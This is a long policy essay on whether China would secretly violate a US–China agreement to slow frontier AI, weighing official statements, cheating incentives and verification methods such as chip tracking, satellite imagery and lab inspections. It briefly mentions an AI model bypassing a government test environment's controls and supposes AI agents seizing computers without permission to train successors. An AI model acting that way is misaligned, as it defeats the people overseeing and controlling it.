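In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published an article about the danger of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would rapidly become far more capable. According to jacquesthibs's summary, AI systems might then develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

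On a cautious reading, the article gives the journal's own view and does not announce a change of policy. It doesn't call for slowing down. The meaning of its key term, *zhineng baofa*, is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence that need not involve machines improving themselves.

Both readings could be right. Editors at *Qiushi* would be unlikely to publish an alarming article on a sensitive subject that the leadership wanted to play down, so the leadership must at least find the idea acceptable. But that does not show that Xi believes it.

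It is also unclear whether such a belief would make China more or less likely to cheat. Leaders who expected an uncontrolled AI to threaten human survival should have less reason to build one in secret, where fewer experts could check the work. But anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion also has reason to fear that a rival will reach one first. Several American executives hold both beliefs, and their companies are still developing more advanced AI.

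### Official promises, and how cheap they are

Chinese officials have said for years that they want to cooperate on AI risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, collected their statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and a global framework based on consensus. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations said that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

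MIRI chose these quotations because they were encouraging, as the title makes clear, but none of the officials offers to cap training compute, halt frontier development or admit foreign inspectors. They mostly support discussions and institutions under the United Nations. Gregory Kulacki writes in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* that Chinese leaders are also open to sharing what they have learned about AI. That would be welcome, but it would not limit AI development.

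Speeches at Davos are very weak evidence of whether China would cheat on an agreement, because honest governments and those that would later cheat both want to look responsible and get the other side to negotiate. Game theorists call such statements "cheap talk", meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making them.

Documents that Chinese regulators write for Chinese companies are somewhat better evidence, because they are not written mainly to impress foreigners. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes several. In September 2024 a safety framework drawn up under the internet regulator's guidance said it could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A year later the regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control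 a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website mentioned threats to human survival. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behavior.

The *Qiushi* article therefore had precedents, and Beijing's concern about losing control goes back at least two years. It would be strange for Beijing to make this much effort purely to deceive.

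China has also shown that it is willing to delay its own companies. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for the regulator to finish its rules and license the chatbot for public release. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk cites this as evidence that Beijing isn't racing. The delay was a real sacrifice, so it is stronger evidence than official statements alone. But the licenses control what the public can use, which the Party has its own reasons to care about, and Baidu could keep improving the model while it waited. A restraint agreement would limit development itself.

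The Party also seems to worry more about other dangers. In a September essay on AI, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "hostile forces" of using AI-generated content to spread political rumors. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's infrastructure. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. A government with these fears would want to limit American hacking tools and control what its citizens read. It could do much of that without limiting frontier development, and it might see a powerful Chinese model as a defense.

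### A slowdown as containment

Chinese experts, as well as the two ministries, responded to Amodei's September proposal to slow AI development. Qi (2026) quoted several of them in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. They saw the proposal and the Trump administration's refusal to slow down as two versions of the same policy. Li Yong, a researcher at a trade association, called talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

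*Global Times* picks experts who agree with its line, but the suspicion has a basis. Amodei's essay asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and to crack down on distillation. China has only about one-seventh of America's computing power, according to The Economist. It would have faced tighter limits on that power in return for a slowdown that no American law required. Someone in Beijing could reasonably see that as a bad offer even if they took the risks seriously.

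Some people who build the models share this distrust. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates part of a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu expects AI to match him at his own specialized programming within a year. He writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. Many employees of American laboratories describe the same pressure. Liu wants everyone to have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

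Chinese analysts seem to say little in public about whether the United States would cheat on an AI agreement. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert whom Qi interviewed, comes closest. He predicted that no American company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Dodge and Hochberg say nearly the same about Beijing, and like Ma, they infer it from what the other side would gain.

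Ma, though, was talking about companies and a proposal that no government had adopted. He did not say that Washington would sign a treaty and secretly break it. Another of Qi's experts, Zhou Mi, who works at a research institute on international trade, thinks Americans are suspicious because they expect foreign governments to treat them as Washington would treat those governments in the same position. If he is right, that explains why Americans claim China would run covert projects, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong.

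### What the racing debate leaves out

Most of these specialists were responding to Americans who said that China was racing, so they had little reason to discuss cheating on an agreement. The ChinaTalk article examines what China seeks to pursue and does not discuss what it would do under a treaty. The Wire China essay finds a "strong appetite for cooperation on risks", which is about willingness to talk. Chan's statement is about competition. Readers who accept all three still have to work out what they imply about an agreement.

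If the specialists are right that China is not racing to build AGI, that is some evidence that it would not cheat on an agreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 percent of governments that would cheat on an AI agreement would race openly before signing it, as would 70 percent of governments that would comply. Proof that China was racing would then multiply the odds of cheating by only about 1.4, while proof that it was not racing would divide them by 6. The specialists' conclusion should therefore reassure an American negotiator more than the opposite conclusion should alarm one.

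Beijing's unhurried approach to AGI is evidence against future cheating only if Beijing was holding back by choice. If it was short of chips, a government that intended to cheat would have seemed just as unhurried as an honest one. An agreement could also change what China's leaders want. Leaders who had thought of AI as a tool for factories might wonder why the Americans were so anxious to limit it, and begin to want AGI themselves.

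In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, was asked about the belief that China would keep going if America slowed down, and called it "complete BS". Dodge and Hochberg are just as certain of the opposite. But whether China would slow down is a separate question from whether it would cheat on a formal agreement, since a country could slow down when its rival did and cheat later, or refuse to slow down but keep any agreement it made.

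Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real, which suggests that either would be tempted to break an agreement that had no checks. But he doubts that superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead so large that it could disable American nuclear and cyber forces. He says people who work on nuclear security find that idea hard to accept. China's incentive to cheat depends on what its leaders believe, and Sheehan gives only his own opinion. If they agree with him, they would expect to gain much less from cheating than in Aschenbrenner's scenario, where a lead of a few months is decisive.

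Sheehan recommends "parallel" action. Each country would take the safety measures it considers worthwhile even without a matching promise from the other, and would tell the other about them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) adopts this idea for the official talks. MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which neither Biden nor Xi gave anything up.

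Nobody has much reason to cheat on such an arrangement, but it could not produce a real slowdown as long as each country thinks that slowing down alone would hurt it. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this and say that the talks should not aim at a binding treaty, which avoids the compliance problem.

### The specialists who do discuss compliance

Chris McGuire led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, and before that was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. Before the May 2026 summit, he wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China was extremely unlikely to accept meaningful limits on its AI. If it did accept them, he added, the agreement would be impossible to verify and "China is unlikely to abide by it."

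He gives several reasons. China's record of keeping arms control commitments is poor, he says, though he names no cases, and the actual record is mixed. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to Washington helped to bring about the Soviet Union's decline. China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into their first agreements. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the American side sent technical experts, and the Chinese side sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire also cites China's efforts to steal American AI technology. (One of the best-known theft cases has since become weaker. A California judge overturned the jury's verdict of economic espionage against the former Google engineer Linwei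 Ding, according to The Wire China.)

Most of this explains why China would refuse to sign. A strategist who thinks the Soviet Union fell partly because it conceded too much will advise against conceding, but that alone doesn't show he would advise signing and cheating. Dodge and Hochberg say Beijing strongly prefers arms control on AI because it plans to cheat, while McGuire says it regards arms control "with extreme skepticism". The evidence favors McGuire, since Chinese officials praise broad frameworks but have avoided anything that would limit frontier development. If Beijing thought it could break an agreement whenever it liked, it would have less reason to be so careful about signing one.

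Unlike Dodge and Hochberg, McGuire says how American policy could change China's behavior. He wants Washington to tighten export controls until the American lead grows from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that China would then be more willing to negotiate limits on American AI, and "far more likely to comply" because it would fear detection and reprisal.

He says an agreement would be impossible to verify today, but he expects superior American AI to make China fear detection and doesn't explain how the AI would find a hidden project. Pressure could also make China more tempted to cheat. Chan told Congress that export controls had already pushed Beijing into a national effort to make its own chips. If China were two years behind and had little leverage, it might see a secret project as its only way to catch up. Chinese officials who suspect that safety talks are a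 form of containment would also find plenty of support for that view in an article that recommends "maximum pressure" first and an agreement later.

*Local detours on a narrow path* considers how weak enforcement could lead China to break an AI treaty. Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce even national law consistently, so companies might ignore a treaty that the leadership meant to keep. The essay's counterexample is civil nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections in China alongside two Chinese agencies. This precedent suggests that China can competently carry out an agreement, but it is weaker evidence that China would be honest about its activities. As a recognized nuclear weapons state, China chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection and does not include its weapons program.

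Chinese scholars who favor cooperation are cautious about verification too. Sun Chenghao, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writes that verification problems and persistent distrust complicate arms control between China and the United States, and that transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities will be hard to achieve soon. He would start with less sensitive subjects. If Beijing comes to see frontier AI as a strategic capability, then on Sun's reasoning it would probably resist the inspections that could reassure Washington. That resistance would look suspicious, but even a government with no secret AGI project might want to keep foreigners away from its military computers.

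His colleague Xiao Qian warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, it may become difficult to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. A similar confusion could arise under a restraint agreement, even if both governments were honest. If a Chinese laboratory's AI agents took over computers without permission and used them to train a stronger model, American intelligence might see what looked like a covert project, and Chinese officials might truthfully deny having ordered one.

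Several of these specialists expect a scare to do more than diplomacy to change China's position. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told The Economist that concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis". McGuire considers waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but thinks it too dangerous to rely on. Scott Singer, in his Carnegie article with Leicht, suggests that Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. There has already been at least one such sign, in August, when a model from the Chinese company Moonshot bypassed the controls of a British government testing environment. A month later, Chinese officials still rejected a slowdown.

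## Whether a hidden project would be found

McGuire thinks China would be far more likely to comply with an agreement if it feared detection and reprisal. If he is right, a forecast of China's conduct depends partly on how easily others could find a hidden project.

### When cheating pays

Cheating is worth the risk only if p, the chance of exposure, is below G/(G + L), where G is the gain from a hidden project and L is the loss from getting caught.

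Suppose that G is 10, in arbitrary units. If exposure would bring only bad publicity and a few sanctions, L might be 5. The threshold is then 10/15, so the other side would need a better than 67 percent chance of finding the project to make cheating a bad bet. If exposure would restart the American programs and bring heavy trade penalties, L might be 40. The threshold then falls to 10/50, or 20 percent, and even a detection system that missed three projects in four would make cheating a bad bet.

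A heavy penalty can therefore make up for mediocre detection. Wagman (2026) argues this in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, drawing on experience of policing money laundering. Perfect verification is impossible, Wagman writes, so the aim should be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying is the rational choice.

The penalty also has to be believable. Germany's opponents knew it was violating the Versailles Treaty and did little, so the penalty, L, was close to zero. If G is 10 and L is 1, a country can expect to gain from cheating until the chance of exposure reaches 91 percent. The risk that a breach would go unpunished is a better argument against an AI agreement than the claim that nobody could detect one, and better satellites would not reduce that risk.

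The formula also doesn't account for China's leaders acting on their own estimate of p, which might be far from the true figure. Washington could raise that estimate by revealing what its intelligence agencies can detect, but the agencies usually prefer to keep this secret.

The formula also assumes that exposure eliminates the gain. If the cheater has already built or learned something worth half of G by the time the project is exposed, the threshold becomes G/(G/2 + L). With L at 40, it rises only from 20 to 22 percent. With L at 5, it rises to 100 percent, so cheating is worthwhile unless exposure is certain.

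In the extreme case, a successful cheater becomes too powerful to punish, and only detection before that point counts. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, have a model that covers this. In each period, a state that is secretly arming has a chance λ of succeeding and, if it does not succeed, a chance τ of getting caught. If we ignore the cost of the secret work, their condition for a deal without inspections to hold comes down to:

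S ≥ W × λ / (λ + τ(1 − λ))

S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most one side can offer the other for complying. W is how much better off the cheater would be after succeeding than after getting caught. The fraction is the chance that the project succeeds before anyone detects it.

If a secret project has a 5 percent chance of succeeding and a 10 percent chance of being detected each month, it succeeds first about 34 percent of the time. If the monthly chance of success rises to 20 percent and the chance of detection stays the same, that figure rises to 71 percent. The same satellites and informants could therefore be good enough while superintelligence is years away but inadequate when it is months away. The model assumes that everyone learns at once when a state succeeds, but a government might be able to keep a powerful AI system secret for some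 time.

### What each method observes

Researchers who study verification tend to prefer counting chips to searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024) give several reasons in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Secret data centers may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Chip production depends on very few suppliers, mainly TSMC, ASML and the three companies that make high-speed memory for AI chips.

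*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center. If they did, a hidden stock of chips could not grow after the agreement began, and it would gradually become obsolete. Most of the companies involved are now outside China. As China makes more of its own chips, the United States would depend more on records from Chinese factories, which it could not trust without inspectors there.

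Existing chips are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research group that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, and knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch looked only for large facilities, and the ones it has located house only 15 percent of the total.

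Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellite images reliably reveal data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly because these have large cooling equipment. Ten megawatts is enough for around 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In the test behind this figure, a computer program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study based on public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

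Electricity records show which customers draw a large, steady load. Data centers do, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, with 70 percent confidence, of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, though it probably misses some in China. Analysts could check that many sites one at a time, but American analysts could see the records only if Chinese utilities cooperated.

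All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state did try to hide one, outsiders could not rule out a site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They think hiding 100,000 would be difficult and warn that the whole range is very uncertain.

Inspectors could start without new technology. According to Scher and Thiergart, they could visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. For undeclared sites, the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model. It lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes something similar for AI but notes that no country has ever demanded such an inspection under the convention. Inspectors would also need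 a lead from another source to know where to look.

People who work on a project are one such source. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six "layers" of verification and say they think each could eventually work by itself. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and intelligence gathering. The technical layers need substantial research before they could withstand a determined state. Whistleblower programs and interviews are ready now, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

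China's secret EUV project gives a rough idea of how likely a hidden project is to be exposed. If 3,000 people had worked on it for an average of five years before anyone talked to reporters, that would be one leak per 15,000 person-years. At the same rate, an AI project with 500 staff would have about a 3 percent chance of exposure each year, far below either of the thresholds above.

But nobody had offered the EUV engineers a reward or a safe way out. Scher suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and offering asylum to their families. If such a program made people ten times as likely to talk, the annual chance of exposure would be about 28 percent. That would deter a government that faced a heavy penalty but not one that faced a light one. (The staff numbers and the tenfold increase are guesses.)

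Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. The Soviet record is consistent with this, since a satellite found the radar and a defector revealed the scale of the biological weapons program. AI research is probably harder to find than a weapons program, because only its chips and data centers have a notable physical footprint. For now, though, agencies have a manageable number of people to watch, as Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. This advantage will shrink if AI systems take over the research, because a covert project may then need few human experts.

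Researchers differ on how well countries could verify an agreement. Scher and Thiergart think that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice, given strong political will and some access, though most of the methods they describe need years of development. Baker and colleagues say that states "could eventually" verify compliance. Scher is uncertain, and calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge. For the formula, a negotiator needs the chance that all the methods together would find a project, but Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve.

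### The size of a hidden training run

How noticeable a training run is depends on how many operations it needs. California's AI safety law uses 10²⁶ operations as a threshold. A chip like the H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. At the practical rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, so about 29,000 chips could finish it in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). They would draw about 40 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the equipment.

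The hidden site would need about 4 percent as much power as the largest AI data center in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's ranking put at an estimated 946 megawatts in September 2026. It would still use four times as much power as the smallest data centers that satellites reliably reveal. Its 29,000 chips would be less than 3 percent of the 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China but does not trace to a company.

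The table applies the same assumptions to runs of other sizes. The smallest run is the maximum size that would be allowed under the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

| Training run | Operations | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the draft agreement | 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
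| Anthropic's preferred threshold for regulation | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| Largest Chinese run in Luong's comparison | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 | 6 megawatts |
| California's threshold | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 megawatts |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement they propose would be much harder to verify than a cap at the level of Grok 4, and they would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. A stricter limit makes the world safer if everyone keeps to it, but a much smaller hidden site would be enough to break it.

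Figures released in December 2026 make the problem worse. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some highly capable models and that the company had been recommending 10²⁵ since June. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

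Smaller runs weaken some kinds of monitoring more than others. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 4 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably. Chip counting still works in principle, because inspectors can track each chip individually. But it would have to be extremely thorough, because such a run needs only 2,900 chips, about one in every 7,000 of the world's frontier AI chips. Informants lose less of their value, since a smaller computer does not necessarily mean a smaller staff.

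The figures may understate how much compute a secret Chinese project would need. Another user pointed out in reply to backslashN that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. A Chinese project would need more compute for the same result unless its methods were equally good, and it could no longer rely on copying newer American models.

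A training run is also only part of a project. At $2 per chip-hour, the run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about 70 times as much. Much of that pays for serving customers, which a secret project would not have to do, but developers also need chips for the many experiments they run to find out which ideas work.

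It is uncertain how many chips a covert project would need. Scher cites a study of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had come up with about half of them using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to surpass the best existing models would have to test their ideas at a larger scale. A covert project could probably do some useful research undetected, but it would become easier to find as it tried to turn that research into a better model than anyone else had.

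Some scientists at the American companies are considering limits that do not depend on compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pacing development partly by how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. Such a limit would track capability more closely than a count of operations. But applying it requires testing the model, so it would not help find an undeclared one.

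### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. They argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, and that AI is not a weapon in this sense. The same model, they say, can write a legal brief and then help with a hacking campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They add that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, model weights, engineering talent or electricity.

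The example is a good argument against an agreement that limits how each side may use AI, such as the promise about military decisions that Trump and Xi reportedly made in Shenzhen. It is less persuasive against a limit on training, because inspectors would need to know whether thousands of chips had spent months training a model, not what the model was for.

Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to deny China advanced chips, and that policy depends on knowing where the chips go. They say the supply chain has chokepoints, mostly in American and allied hands, that could last five to ten years. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same chokepoints to make chip tracking feasible. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that export controls are worth having even if some chips get through, because they slow China without slowing the United States, whereas a treaty that one side evaded would slow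 the side that complied. This is a fair point, but it makes verification a matter of degree. A treaty could tolerate some missing chips if there were too few to change who was ahead.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, take nearly the opposite view in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. They believe an agreement could do without futuristic monitoring technology. Under their proposal, which they call whole-lab inspection, the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would work alongside staff and question them. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of how the company used its chips, but could not change anything. AI companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes.

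This kind of access would let inspectors enforce quite detailed rules. For example, they could check which jobs used the most computing power and whether AI systems were designing their own successors without human supervision. Choussat and Khoja compare hiding a forbidden training run from inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. That seems plausible for a company under inspection.

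But a covert project could be outside the companies under inspection. Choussat and Khoja discuss hidden sites in a single paragraph. They would require the main chip suppliers to hand over their production and sales records, compare the total with the chips in declared projects, and check satellite images and electricity use as an extra precaution. They say governments could then measure the number of chips "confidently", but they give no margin of error, and the millions of chips that Epoch has not traced suggest that the error could be large. They also note that American and Russian inspectors once counted nuclear warheads by hand, but counting the warheads at a declared base is much easier than showing that there are no others elsewhere.

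Whole-lab inspection would still make a separate secret project harder. The inspectors would know the leading researchers and might notice if dozens of them left together. Scher describes a related measure in which inspectors would review the training code in declared data centers for unfamiliar methods. This would prevent a secret team from using the country's largest computers to scale up its discoveries.

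Choussat and Khoja also argue that a country that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets to spies, and its rival would catch up. If so, a cheater would have less to gain. Halving G from 10 to 5 while L stays at 40 lowers the threshold from 20 percent to 11 percent. However, spies can only steal from a project they have found.

### Why an honest government might refuse

Inspections thorough enough to show whether a state is hiding a project may be more than either government would accept. Coe and Vaynman argue that mistrust alone should not prevent arms control, because a state that fears cheating could ask to inspect and a state that means to comply could agree. The obstacle, in their account, is that inspections can also reveal information that helps the inspectors' government win a war or overthrow the other government. An agreement works only if inspections reveal enough to make cheating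 risky but not so much that the inspected state becomes unsafe, and often no level of access does both.

Their main example is Iraq after the Gulf War. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow it, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the world that the weapons programs were over, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany.

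AI laboratories are difficult to inspect without exposing their secrets. Inspectors who could read a company's code and messages might learn how to copy its models, which military agencies it worked for, and what software flaws its AI had found in foreign networks. Choussat and Khoja reply that spies can already steal most trade secrets from AI companies. That may be true, but a government could still refuse to hand over what it suspects others are stealing, and military secrets are presumably better protected than commercial ones. The US government would probably object to Chinese inspectors at OpenAI as strongly as the Chinese government would object to American inspectors at DeepSeek.

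If China refused inspectors, many Americans would take it as proof that China meant to cheat. Suppose that 95 percent of governments that planned to cheat would refuse whole-lab inspection, and that 80 percent of honest ones would too. A refusal would then raise a 40 percent estimate of cheating to only 44 percent. Acceptance would be far more informative, because it would lower the same estimate to 14 percent. (These numbers are invented too.)

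A device that confirmed that a data center had followed the rules, and revealed nothing else, would remove most of a government's reason to keep inspectors out. Baker and colleagues describe several possible designs, but they say that states could probably get around the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. Choussat and Khoja are right that inspectors could verify a great deal without such devices, but if Coe and Vaynman are right, governments may not agree to any verification until the devices exist.

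Governments can also avoid the problem by limiting only what they can monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman say that the most successful arms control between the world wars covered only the building of large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements limited weapons that each side could monitor on its own. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a limit on very large data centers, which satellites can see. China and the United States might accept that more easily than foreign inspectors. But if developers can train frontier models with 4 megawatts of power, such a limit would no longer prevent much.
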